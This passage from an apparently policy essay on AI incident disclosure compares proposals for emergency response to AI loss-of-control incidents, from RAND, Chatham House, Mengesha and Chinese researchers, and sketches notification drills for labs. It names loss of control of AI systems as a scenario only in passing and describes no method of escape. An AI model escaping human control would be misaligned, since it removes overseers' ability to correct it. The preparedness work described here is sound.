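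The lab should therefore leave its own embarrassment out of C and count a victim's losses in full. Staff should write down p, L and C for every decision, including decisions not to give notice. An outside auditor could then check their estimates. If a third of the alerts that staff had rated at 2 per cent turned out to be real, for example, the auditor would know those ratings were far too low.

### What others have proposed

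Several published proposals address parts of the same problem, but they focus more on governments and on coordination between organisations. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China could adapt its existing system for disasters.

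| Proposal | Main idea | Use during an incident | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Shared definitions, escalation protocols and regular exercises | Staff know when to escalate | Governments and labs do not yet agree on the warning signs |
| Chatham House | Draft agreements and emergency channels before a crisis | Officials and labs can talk at once | States have to cooperate before they feel any urgency |
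| Mengesha | A registry of each organisation's "if-then" plans | Each organisation knows what the others will do | Companies dislike giving up their flexibility |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability | Labs and authorities have dedicated channels | Companies can weaken voluntary policies |

They agree that people should settle triggers and channels before anything goes wrong. Chatham House draws a comparison with the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 climate agreement on gases called hydrofluorocarbons. American officials had a full draft ready years before countries adopted it, so negotiators could move fairly quickly once the politics allowed. But the agreement still depended on political will, and in an AI crisis countries might have only hours to find it.

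Mengesha's registry would do the most to fix the failure in the Medicare case. A public authority would write scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps. If OpenAI and Services Australia had both filed plans, somebody might have noticed that OpenAI would report a break-in to an inbox that the agency checked once a day.

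Mengesha also suggests that organisations could put up a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own triggers are met. That would give a lab a financial reason to speak, which might offset its wish to protect its reputation. But a lab could avoid the penalty by filing vague triggers, so the authority would need the power to reject them.

China has official guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, updated in September 2025, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Their proposal is mostly about prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. They also recommend reviewing incidents without blaming individuals, so that the people closest to the event speak honestly about it.

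One reason for caution about any voluntary protocol is that a lab can abandon it. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A lab could just as easily drop a promise to phone victims within an hour, unless a law or contract required it to keep that promise.

### Have labs rehearsed any of this?

No AI lab appears to have published the results of an exercise testing how it would inform outsiders. The closest is the study by Gomez and colleagues, which was modelled on security teams' tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imaginary attack. They asked which criterion would have caught each incident and what evidence would have been available at the time. This method can expose a badly written trigger, but it cannot show whether the people contacted would respond.

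*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop procedures for incidents and run exercises to test its readiness. The review criticises the commitment for describing future plans instead of existing procedures, and for omitting how Anthropic would share information with outsiders during an incident.

Chatham House has run scenario exercises for policymakers, which it says pushed them to think about the wider consequences of their choices. It also recommends practising how to describe a crisis to the public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls current responses to AI incidents "fragmented and sometimes improvised", and asks for tested playbooks for developers, the organisations that use their models, and regulators. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now includes emergency exercises involving AI in its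 criteria for assessing governments' readiness.

A useful exercise could be simple. Someone rings every emergency contact at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and records how long it takes until a person repeats the message back. Another team gets a fictional log entry and has 30 minutes to choose a level, make the calls and write a notice. Halfway through, the organisers reveal that a second company is affected, or that the event was a false alarm, so that the team has to send a correction too. Hawaii's missile drills had left out the correction. Every message should include the word "exercise" at the start and the end, and the test system should be unable to send a real alert.
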